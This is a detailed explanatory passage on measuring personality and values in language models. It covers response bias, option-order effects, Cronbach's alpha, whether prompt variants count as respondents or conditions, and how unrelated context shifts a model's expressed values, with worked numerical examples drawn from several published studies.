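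Models also differ in which position they favor. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) summarizes experiments in which all nine models chose an option more often when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, chose one option more than 20 times as often in last place as in first. Reversing the options left 69% of answers unchanged for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), where 17 models each chose among ten responses to a value dilemma, the first place had a slight advantage. Without an order effect, each response would have been in first place 10% of the times it was chosen. The highest share for any response was 15.6%. The size of the order effect depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to measure it in their own study.

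Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared models with people more broadly in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They used some changes to questions that are known to shift human answers and others, such as typing errors, that should not matter. According to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), they tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions and found that the models' answers generally didn't shift the way people's do. Training on human feedback made models less sensitive to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to the others.

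People tend to agree with statements, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards answering "no", even where "no" meant agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence* reports that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Such differences are a particular problem for studies that compare models, because they can look like differences in character.

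### Fifty-six models as fifty-six respondents

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from such biases. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item questionnaire on the five broad personality traits, counting each model as one respondent, and compared them with 20,993 people. Ten of the models were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They presented each item in a fresh conversation at temperature 0, so there was almost no sampling noise.

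The questionnaire has two kinds of items for each trait. On a forward item for neuroticism, such as "I worry about things", agreement indicates more of the trait. On a reverse item, such as "I keep my cool", it indicates less. Meyer and colleagues write each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is its response bias and ε is noise. The key k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. The trait therefore shifts answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, while the bias shifts both in the same direction.

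On a five-point scale, a model with a trait of 3.5 and a bias of 0.8 gives forward answers that average 3 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 4.3 and reverse answers that average 3 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 3.3. Half the difference is 0.5, which is how far the trait lies above the midpoint of 3. The mean of the two averages is 3.8, which is above the midpoint by the bias of 0.8.

The same logic gives a test for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who report more worry also report keeping their cool less, and the forward and reverse averages correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, those who give high answers to one kind of item give high answers to the other, and the correlation is positive. Writing σ_θ² for the variance of the trait between respondents and σ_b² for that of the bias, and ignoring noise, the correlation is

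ρ = (σ_b² − σ_θ²)/(σ_b² + σ_θ²)

and the share due to bias is

σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_θ²) = (1 + ρ)/2

These are the correlations that Meyer and colleagues found:

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% of the variance between models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% of the variance between people. Across the five traits, it accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models and 9% to 16% of the variance between people.

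Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but the correlations were still between 0.55 and 0.74 when those models were excluded. Sühr and colleagues had already found a tendency to agree in three older models. This larger group showed bias toward both agreement and disagreement, so a general tendency to agree with users would not explain it.

These percentages divide the differences between models into trait and bias, so they would also be high if the biases were small and the models' traits almost identical. The size of the bias matters too, and it was smaller in more capable models. The proprietary models' typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages also correlated positively but less strongly, and ten models are too few for a firm conclusion.

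Models can also differ in ways that bias doesn't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, analysed models' ratings of words on 14 scales, including morality and emotional tone. They separated what the models agreed on, each model's general lean towards high or low ratings, and its particular reactions to individual words. These reactions accounted for 4.8% to 34.0% of the variance, depending on the scale. This doesn't contradict Meyer and colleagues, whose percentages cover only trait and bias. Personality questionnaires may be a poor way to find differences between models, since an item such as "I like to go to parties" assumes a life that a model doesn't have.

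### Why balanced items work and more draws don't

Averaging over draws reduces sampling noise but not the bias b, which is the same in every draw. If a questionnaire has only forward items, the expected squared error of a model's score on one item is b² + σ²/n, where σ² is the sampling variance and n is the number of draws. With a bias of 0.8 and the sampling variance of 0.40 from the 2,000-answer example, the error is 0.64 + 0.40 = 1.04 for one draw and 0.644 for a hundred, and no number of draws can bring it below 0.64. Adding forward items doesn't lower that limit, because each item has the same bias. Because the bias recurs each time the questionnaire is given, it can also produce a high test-retest figure.

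Reverse items help because the researcher turns their answers around before scoring. On a five-point scale, the model's reverse average of 3.3 becomes 6 − 3.3 = 2.7, which is its trait minus its bias. The forward average of 4.3 is its trait plus its bias, so the mean of the two is exactly 3.5. In general, if a share p of the items is reversed, the expected score is

θ + (1 − 2p)b

| Share of reverse items | Expected score |
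|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 |

By choosing the items, a researcher could move the same model from well above the midpoint to below it.

Unbalanced questionnaires also look more reliable than they are. Meyer and colleagues added 24 measures of risk-taking to the five personality scales and calculated how strongly the items on each measure correlated with one another. For the models, this consistency fell almost in a straight line as the share of reverse items rose. The correlation between the two across the 29 measures was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. The models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha between 0.85 and 0.96 on measures where nearly all the items were forward, but almost no consistency where half were reversed.

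Balancing cancels the bias only if the bias is equally strong on both kinds of items and the reverse items measure the same trait. It also can't recover information that the answers don't contain. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a balanced score of 3, but this isn't evidence of a moderate personality, just as the 50% in the authority example wasn't evidence of a divided public.

The equivalent for option order is a balanced set of orders. *GYROval* recommends cyclic permutation, which moves each option through every position once, so five options need 5 orders instead of all 120. This deals with preferences for a position or a letter, but a tendency to agree requires reverse items, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale on every item did not solve the problem. They suggest reversing it on half the items, but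 nobody has yet tested whether this separates trait from bias.

### Different readouts of the same model

Some of the instability that studies attribute to models comes from how researchers read out the answers. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of doing this on ten open models, using 32 million simulated answers to political surveys from the United States and Germany. Each answer came from a persona based on a real respondent. The researchers listed the options in the original and reversed order, with and without index labels such as letters. They measured whether a persona's answer stayed the same using Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

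| Readout | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Model states a probability for each option | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Model can only return a valid option | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free answer, classified afterwards | 0.54 | 0.76 |

First-token probabilities, the method that made the opinion poll reading popular, were the least stable of the four, possibly because a chat model often starts its reply with words such as "My answer is". In those cases, the option probabilities at the first token describe an answer the model was unlikely to give at that point.

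Overall, stated probabilities came closest to the distributions of human groups. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also found that stated probabilities did better than token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they tested, although they kept using token probabilities for base models. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated probabilities too, because token probabilities are usually concentrated on far fewer answers than human opinion is. A model that always picks A puts all its probability on one option in each order and shows an even split only after averaging across orders, so this concentration can be consistent with the even answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

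A closer match doesn't show what the numbers measure. As in the experiments by Jang and colleagues, a stated distribution is the model's description of how a group would answer, whereas token probabilities describe which answer the model itself would return. The two can favour different options for the same group and question, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures this disagreement. Switching from one to the other can therefore change what is being measured as well as the amount of error.

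Even with a full set of probabilities, researchers must choose how to turn them into a single answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each point on a scale and no text. Suppose such a model returns 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40 for the points from 1 to 5. Rounding the mean of 3.9 gives 4, taking the most likely answer gives 5, and drawing at random could give any point from 1 to 5. If 100 personas all had these probabilities, their answers would have a variance of 0 under either of the first two methods and about 1.39 with random draws.

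Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the models profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and compared the answers to 68 survey items with those of real employees. Drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities brought the distribution for each item close to the human one, but it made the correlations between items less human for every model, because each draw was independent given the profile. On a combined score for similarity to the human data, the best decision model would have ranked 27th among 47 text-generating models with rounded means and 5th with the most likely option, although much of that gain came from the noisiest part of the score. They therefore want researchers to choose how to turn probabilities into answers before scoring any.

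## Prompt variants as simulated respondents or as test conditions

Cronbach's alpha requires respondents who differ from one another. Meyer and colleagues got those differences by testing 56 models. A researcher who studies a single model has to create them, usually by changing the prompt. Two personality studies varied the prompt in similar ways, but one treated each version as a simulated person, while the other treated each version as a condition under which the same model took the same test.

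### Two studies with a shared instruction

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of Google's PaLM, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. Their main questionnaire was the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which measures the five broad personality traits. They also used the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI) and 11 scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity.

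Each prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched one of 50 short biographies, such as one of a bearded truck driver who lives on a farm. The researchers combined the biographies with five introductory phrases, among them "Thinking about the statement" and "Regarding the statement", and with five versions of the text that explains the answer scale. This gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 combinations, which they call simulated response profiles. Each profile answered 419 items, giving 523,750 answers per model. The model received one item at a time, and the researchers recorded the option with the highest probability, so the answers contained no sampling noise.

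A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Its main claim is that personality measurements are reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts, and that the evidence for this is stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model has a stable personality of its own. They used the BFI without biographies and varied five features of the prompt. Two of their five instructions came from Serapio-García and colleagues and differ only in whether they ask for "your level of agreement" or "how much you agree". Serapio-García and colleagues count a change from one phrase to the other as a new respondent, while Huang, Jiao and colleagues count it as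 a repeated measurement.

| | Serapio-García and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | 50 biographies, 5 introductory phrases, 5 answer formats | 5 instructions, 5 item wordings, 10 languages, 5 kinds of option label, 2 option orders |
| Combinations | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Each combination counts as | One simulated person | One measurement of the model |

### Alpha with two items

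For a scale with k items, Cronbach's alpha is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Items that correlate make the total scores vary more, which raises alpha. Suppose a researcher asks four personas how talkative and how outgoing they are, using two answer formats, and format B raises every answer by one point:

| Persona | Format A: talkative, outgoing | Format B: talkative, outgoing |
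|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Truck driver | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Nurse | 3, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Student | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Within either format, a persona's first answer does not help predict the second. Each item has a variance of 0.25 and the totals have a variance of 0.5, so alpha is 2 × (1 − 0.5/0.5) = 0. If each of the eight prompts counts as a respondent, each item's variance doubles to 0.5, but the variance of the totals triples to 1.5. Alpha is then 2 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 0.67, entirely because of the answer format. The gardener's two prompts alone would give an alpha of 1. If the model is the only respondent, the totals have no variance and alpha is undefined.

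The format can also lower alpha. Suppose the personas do differ in extraversion, and this adds a variance of 0.25 that both items share. Each item also has its own variance of 0.25, and the format adds another 0.25. If all the personas answer in one format, alpha is 0.67. If each prompt counts as a respondent, alpha is 0.80, because differences in format then count as differences between respondents. If the researcher treats each persona as a respondent and draws a new format for every answer, the variance from format counts as error and alpha falls to 0.50.

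Reverse items change this result, as they did for response bias. If the second item in the table were about how quiet the persona is, a format that raises every answer would lower that item's score after the researcher reversed it. Alpha across the eight prompts would then be −2. The IPIP-NEO has both forward and reverse items, so a format that pushes all answers upwards cannot explain a high alpha on it. A format that makes answers more extreme could still explain one, because it moves a sociable persona's answers up on forward items and down on reverse items.

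These are the lowest and highest alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found for the five IPIP-NEO traits, each calculated across the 1,250 profiles:

| Model | Alpha |
|---|---|
| PaLM 62B, without instruction tuning | −0.55 to 0.67 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 |

They also calculated Guttman's λ₆, which reflects how well the other items predict each item, and McDonald's ω, which estimates how far the items reflect a single factor. A scale had to reach 0.70 on both of these and on alpha. PaLM 62B would have passed on every trait if only ω had been required, because its ω was 1.00 even where alpha was negative.

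A high alpha can also come from response bias or, as Lin warns, from a trained tendency towards socially desirable answers. One check is whether the scores separate the traits. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the correlation between the two questionnaires' scores on the same trait with the correlations between different traits, and wanted an average gap of at least 0.40. GPT-4o's gap was 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's was only 0.28, despite its excellent alphas.

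### Which changes describe another person

Serapio-García and colleagues defend their profiles on two grounds. Reliability and validity are calculated from correlations, which need variation, and they consider reproducible personas a better source of that variation than repeated sampling. The changes in wording also test whether the results depend on one prompt.

The first argument justifies varying the biographies, but it gives no reason to treat the answer format as part of the person, since 50 biographies in a single format would already supply the variation. One format has the respondent rate "how accurate this is about you", and another "how accurate or inaccurate". The extra two words don't suggest a different character, and a survey researcher who changed the wording halfway through an interview would still count one respondent.

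The second argument points towards treating the formats as conditions. A check on wording should show whether the truck driver stays less outgoing than the nurse when the format changes. An alpha across all 1,250 profiles can't show this, because it rises when the format shifts many items together. The correlation between the two questionnaires has the same weakness. Each profile had the same introductory phrase and parallel answer formats on both, so a format effect could raise or lower both scores at once. If "talkative" and "outgoing" in the example were scores on two questionnaires, they would correlate at 0.50 across prompts and at 0 within each format.

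How much this inflated the published figures depends on how strongly the formats affected the answers. The effect appears small, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both studies tested. In Huang and colleagues' data, its average scores under the two shared phrases differed by less than 0.03 points on every trait. The alphas for this model therefore probably come almost entirely from the biographies, although the formats could affect some biographies more than others without changing the averages much.

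But if the formats and phrases make no difference, the 1,250 profiles are just 50 personas, each appearing 25 times. This duplication doesn't change a correlation, but it makes the estimate look far more certain. A correlation of 0.90 has a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.91 with 1,250 independent respondents, and from 0.83 to 0.94 with 50. Serapio-García and colleagues give the duplication as a reason for not relying on factor analysis, since personas that recur with different instructions lack enough random individual variation.

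Even among the 50 biographies, which the researchers took from a collection of dialogues, some people appear twice. A widow who wants to travel the world and become a famous photographer appears again later in the list, with her sentences reordered and one added about liking to take pictures. Tom, whose favourite food is pizza, is also repeated. Each appearance counts as 25 respondents. Reordering a biography is a paraphrase, so any difference between the scores for the widow's two versions would be better treated as error.

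Other biographies come close to answering the questionnaire. One person is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, and another says people notice how organized they are. If the model gives low ratings to every item about being outgoing, the items will correlate, but the model is largely repeating what the prompt supplied. A biography about a favourite food or a pet says much less about personality, so the model has to infer one from loose associations.

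The content of a persona seems to affect how reliable a model's answers are. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, treated each persona given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a respondent. With generic descriptions, GPT-4's answers had promising psychometric properties, while GPT-3.5's did not. With specific demographic profiles, both models' answers had poor properties.

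Serapio-García and colleagues used a cleaner design for shaping personality than for measuring it. They wrote 45 personality profiles, covering nine levels of each of the five traits, with descriptions such as "extremely talkative". They combined these with the 50 biographies to make 2,250 simulated people, all with the same introductory phrase and answer format. Differences between those respondents can only come from the description of the person. The requested level correlated with the measured trait at 0.80 or more, on average, in 11 of the 12 models tested this way.

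### One model under 2,500 conditions

Huang and colleagues argue that researchers have to test a model's reliability across different inputs, because models are more sensitive to input changes than people are. They also object to varying one feature while holding the rest constant, since the conclusion may hold only for the features the researcher fixed. They therefore used every combination of their five features. For each combination, they shuffled the items and showed the model 17 to 27 at a time, with the temperature at 0.

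On this count, the spread across the 2,500 settings measures instability. The table gives the lowest and highest SD among the five traits, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | SD |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.72 to 0.87 |
| People, one test each | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Huang and colleagues call GPT-3.5 Turbo's reliability satisfactory because its answers varied significantly less than people's. But the human SD measures differences between people, so a smaller SD for the model shows only that its answers vary less than people differ from one another. A fairer comparison is with the error in one person's score, which classical test theory estimates as the SD times the square root of 1 minus the reliability. With a human SD of 0.8 and the alpha of 0.87 that Sühr and colleagues report for people on the BFI-2,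 that error is about 0.29. GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread is larger, but the model answered in ten languages, which people usually don't have to do.

GPT-4 Turbo's scores varied about as much across prompts as people's scores vary across individuals. Huang and colleagues still describe the model as consistent because its results cluster in one region instead of filling the whole range of possible scores, but people's results would presumably meet that criterion too.

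Some of the spread probably comes from misread scales. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.1% of the settings were outliers, nearly all of them in Arabic or Chinese with numbered options in descending order. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble matching the numbers to their meanings in those languages. For GPT-4 Turbo, 5.6% of the settings were outliers. If it read the scale backwards in those settings and scored 1.5 on conscientiousness, but scored 4.5 in the others, the reversals alone would give an SD of 0.69. If each setting then counted as a respondent, the nine BFI items on conscientiousness would have an alpha of 0.91, even with 0.40 of noise variance on each item, and the misread settings would look like a small group of people with consistently low conscientiousness.

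Comparing averages one feature at a time can miss such combinations. Huang and colleagues compared each version of a feature, such as an instruction, language or label, with its alternatives, and only 7 of 135 differences exceeded 0.15 points. But in their data, the five features taken separately explain only about a fifth of the variance in GPT-3.5 Turbo's extraversion scores. The rest comes from particular combinations of features and from the random order and grouping of the items. Item wording had the largest separate effect. Two sets of paraphrases, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote and the researchers checked for meaning, differed by 0.44 points on extraversion.

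The way researchers summarize the answers also matters. In an earlier study, Gupta and co-authors found that GPT-3.5's personality scores differed across three instruction templates. Huang and colleagues used all three templates too but reached a different verdict. They suggest this is because the earlier study took the most common answer from a small set of draws, whereas they used means.

Counting settings as test conditions also has a weakness, because some settings may change the respondent. Huang and colleagues included languages partly because personality differs between regions. If a question in Japanese brings out a Japanese perspective, the difference from the English answers is a cultural difference that the model has learned, and averaging over languages removes it. How languages were counted made little difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since each language's average was within 0.14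 points of the average for the other nine. A study of cultural values would have to decide beforehand whether to count languages as respondents or as conditions.

Huang and colleagues treat assigned personalities differently from the other changes. When they told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as a person "with reserved and lower energy levels", its extraversion averaged 2.19, compared with 4.10 for a person full of energy. They read this gap as evidence that the model can represent different people. They therefore treat a description of the person, but not the wording of the test, as changing the respondent, which is close to the rule Serapio-García and colleagues followed when shaping personality.

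Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their design rules out Cronbach's alpha, and they attribute this to the rewritten and translated items. Even with the original items, alpha would need more than one respondent. They still conclude that GPT-3.5 Turbo has satisfactory internal consistency, but their evidence is closer to parallel-forms reliability. A model could have the same extraversion score in all 2,500 settings while its answers to the separate extraversion items contradicted each other.

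### Separate indices for instructions, paraphrases and order

An intermediate practice is to keep the model as the respondent but report the effect of each kind of prompt change separately. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, which introduced TRAIT, a test that presents models with 8,000 everyday situations and asks what to do. They compared TRAIT with existing questionnaires on eight mostly small models, using three indices. Prompt sensitivity is the share of answers that are inconsistent across three instruction templates. Paraphrase sensitivity is the share that change when GPT-3.5 rewords the question. Option-order sensitivity is the share that change when the options are swapped or the scale is reversed.

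| Questionnaire | Prompt | Paraphrase | Option order |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 37.2% | 22.9% | 62.0% |
| IPIP-NEO | 44.5% | 24.5% | 62.3% |
| TRAIT, five broad traits | 31.6% | 24.5% | 33.5% |

The first two rows cover the questionnaires from the two studies above. Reversing the scale changed far more answers than rewording the items did. Serapio-García and colleagues list only answer formats that run from disagreement to agreement or from inaccurate to accurate, so their check on wording did not test scale reversal, the change that affected these models most.

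Lee and colleagues also averaged the three indices into one reliability score, 40.7% for the BFI, which hides the difference between 22.9% and 62.0%. In these indices, a change from 4 to 5 counts the same as a change from 1 to 5. An inconsistency is also more likely across three templates than between two versions, so the prompt figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

The separate indices let researchers treat personas differently from wording. Lee and colleagues told models to act as an assistant with high or low levels of a trait, and the score moved in the instructed direction in 45.0% of cases on the BFI and 77.5% on TRAIT. A large change in response to these personas is evidence for the test's validity, but after a paraphrase it is evidence against the test's reliability.

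Later work also varied the order of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave about two dozen open models the same questionnaires in 250 orders, normally with the earlier questions and answers still in the conversation. Reordering alone shifted scores by an average of 20% of the scale. Huang and colleagues had found no significant effect of question order in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they tested only that model, on 100 of their settings, and showed it many questions at once.

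Tosato and colleagues also found that paraphrasing produced less variation than reordering in models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, and more in the four larger models. A single allowance for prompt sensitivity would therefore be wrong for some models. Answers also varied less when the models played a Buddhist monk and more when they played someone with schizophrenia, so a reliability figure from one set of personas may not apply to another.

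Unlike a reliability coefficient, none of these indices compares the error with the differences between respondents. Using the biographies from Serapio-García and colleagues, a researcher could calculate alpha across the 50 personas separately in each of the 25 prompt forms, then check how well the personas' scores in one form predict their scores in another. The researcher could also check the duplicate widow, whose two sets of scores should agree more closely than those of two different personas.

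## Unrelated context that shifts the values a model expresses

A prompt can also contain text that neither asks the question nor describes the respondent. In 2023, Kovač and colleagues found that the values a model expressed changed when they varied this text and the format of the questions. They concluded that a model shouldn't be thought of as an individual.

### Conversations, code and music

They tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, mainly with two questionnaires. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents read 40 short descriptions of people and rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. Their answers give scores for ten personal values, including benevolence, tradition and power. The Values Survey Module (VSM) has 24 questions and gives scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and indulgence.

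In the first experiment, GPT-4 played a human user and chatted with the model about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke. The user's next message was a questionnaire item. The second experiment presented the items in five formats: an ordinary chat, a configuration file, Python code, C++ code and LaTeX. The third put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre (classical, gospel, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz or reggae) before each item.

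The model answered each item separately, without seeing its other answers. The researchers always took the most likely option, so the answers contained no sampling noise. They repeated each questionnaire with 50 random option orders per context, making option order the planned source of variation within a context.

| What varied | Personal values that shifted | Cultural values that shifted | Correlation between value profiles |
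|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation topic | All 10 | All 6 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Text format | All 10 | All 6 | 0.05 to 0.86 |
| Music paragraph | 9 (not power) | 4 (not power distance or masculinity) | 0.77 to 0.92 |

The last column shows how similar the model's scores on ten personal values were in two contexts. For each of 50 option orders, Kovač and colleagues correlated the scores in one context with those in the other, then averaged the correlations. The range covers all pairs of contexts.

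The music paragraphs shifted nearly every personal value significantly but hardly changed the model's priorities. For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.83 for children who retook a values questionnaire after three months. The text formats had a much larger effect, with the chat and C++ profiles almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

### What the analysis of variance compares

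To test whether a value shifted, Kovač and colleagues used a one-way analysis of variance. It compares the differences between contexts with the variation inside each context:

F = n × (variance of the context means) / (average variance within a context)

Here n is the number of questionnaires per context, which was 50. If context has no effect, F should be around 1. In this test, variation from option order is the noise, and variation between contexts is the effect to be detected. The researchers tested ten personal values and six cultural ones, so they required p-values below 0.05/10 = 0.005 for the personal values and 0.05/6 = 0.0083 for the cultural ones.

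Suppose the mean benevolence scores after five conversations are 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and option order gives the scores in each context an SD of 0.3. The context means have a variance of 0.025, so with 50 option orders per context, F is 50 × 0.025/0.09 = 13.9, far above the threshold for significance of about 3.8. With only five option orders per context, the same means and SD would give an F of 1.4, which isn't significant. A significant result shows that the contexts differ, but a difference of only 0.4 points on a six-point scale can be highly significant if the researcher runs enough option orders.

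The example has 250 questionnaires with an overall mean of 5.0, though someone who regards each context as a different respondent would report five means instead. As with the 2,000 answers earlier, the other figures depend on who counts as a respondent:

| Who counts as a respondent | SD between respondents | Standard error of the mean | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each questionnaire | 0.33 | 0.021 | 1 (same context and order) |
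| Each context | 0.15 | 0.042 for one context | 0.20 (one new order per context) |
| The model, with contexts as a random facet | None | 0.071 | Undefined |

The music experiment used only one paragraph per genre. A significant difference between gospel and jazz could come from the genres or from the length, vocabulary or wording of the two paragraphs. Running more option orders can't separate these explanations. That would take several paragraphs per genre.

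### Option orders in place of people

Kovač and colleagues also compared the shifts with changes in people's values, using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the SD within the groups. The largest d they found in human studies was 0.53, for changes in conformity between ages 20 and 28 and for changes in benevolence after people read a text written to promote it. For ChatGPT, the largest d was 5.86, for the difference in power between the chat and C++ formats.

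These figures have different denominators. In the human studies, the SD measures how much people differ from one another. For ChatGPT, it measures how much the scores vary with option order, because the researchers treated each of the 50 orders as a participant. They call this analogy imperfect but sound, since participants and orders both make the results more robust. Suppose a human score and a model score each rise by half a point. If the SD is 0.9 across people and 0.1 across option orders, d is 0.56 for the people and 5 for the model. The model would seem to have changed nine times as much, although the change in points is the same.

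The denominator also affects comparisons between models. A model whose answers depend heavily on option order has a large SD, which makes its d small even if its values are not stable. Of six models tested with the five text formats, Zephyr-7b-beta had the second-smallest average d, 0.43, but the lowest average correlation between its value profiles, 0.13.

The rank-order correlations have a similar problem. In human studies, these are test-retest correlations across people. Kovač and colleagues ranked the 50 option orders instead of people and found an average correlation of 0.36 between conversation topics. A high correlation would mean that the option orders that raise benevolence after a chess conversation also raise it after a joke, which is a persistent response bias.

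Kovač and colleagues also ranked the topics and compared the rankings under different option orders, which gave a correlation of 0.42. They read both correlations as measures of stability and found both lower than in people. But a higher second correlation would be stronger evidence that context matters, because it would mean that each topic shifts the value consistently, whatever the option order.

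People's answers also depend on context to some extent. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models affect people, distinguishes a person's underlying value hierarchy, which usually changes only over years, from the priorities they express at a given moment, which depend more on context. A fair comparison would therefore give people the PVQ after similar conversations.

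### Perspectives, characters and authors

Kovač and colleagues call a model a "superposition of perspectives", borrowing "superposition" from quantum physics, where a particle has several possible states until a measurement produces one of them. They argue that a model can likewise express many sets of values, and that each prompt brings out one. They attribute this to training on texts that many people and communities wrote from different points of view. They also argue that every use of a model brings out some perspective, since even the choice of language affects the values it expresses.

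Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that to predict the next words well, a model has to infer what sort of person wrote the previous ones. He demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, including any contradictions between them. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labels showing which kind of author wrote each one.

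The network's articles contradicted one another, but about a third were consistent with the first kind of author and another third with the second. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's statements 89% of the time. He concludes that a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs has no beliefs as a whole, and that only the authors it models have beliefs.

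In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a chatbot as playing a character that the prompt introduces and the conversation develops. More precisely, they say the model keeps a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation continues. They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the model says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. Their argument is about base models, which they say have no authentic voice of their own.

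Kovač and colleagues regard the role-play view as close to theirs, but a perspective is broader than a character. An automatic process can produce a log file, and thousands of people may contribute to a program, so neither the file nor the program has a single character's perspective. The C++ format can therefore bring out a perspective even if it doesn't suggest a particular person.

This breadth makes their view harder to test. If every prompt brings out a perspective, any shift in the answers counts as a change of perspective, even if it happens because the model has trouble matching letters to options in C++ code. Yet Kovač and colleagues treat option order as noise and average over it. Andreas's account suggests a reason to treat option order differently from a paragraph about gospel music. The paragraph may be evidence about its author or intended readers, while the order of the options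 is almost no evidence of who wrote a text.

### What would count as a persona shift

A significant difference between contexts shows that the answers depend on context, but not that a different respondent with coherent values gave them. The invented PVQ scores below illustrate three ways an assistant's answers might change. The scale runs from 1 to 6, so its midpoint is 3.5.

| Value | Ordinary chat | Priorities half as strong | Letters picked by position | More traditional persona |
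|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Tradition | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Stimulation | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Power | 2.0 | 2.75 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

A model that always picks the same position would average 3.5 on every value, because the researcher shuffles the options. Compared with ordinary chat, its benevolence score would fall and its power score would rise. Both changes could be highly statistically significant, even though the scores would not measure the model's values.

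The correlation between profiles doesn't identify the persona either, because it can be lowest when there is no persona. The correlation between ordinary chat and the column with weaker priorities is 1. For the more traditional persona, it is still 0.87, because benevolence and power haven't changed. If the model has no persona and picks letters by position, the correlation is undefined, or close to 0 with a little noise.

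A regression separates the three cases:

new score = a + b × old score + u

The constants a and b are the same for all values. Giving higher answers to everything raises a, while weaker priorities lower b. The remainder u is the change specific to each value. In the example, u is 0 for every value in the two middle columns. For the more traditional persona, a is 0, b is 1, and u is +1 for tradition, −1 for stimulation and 0 for the other two.

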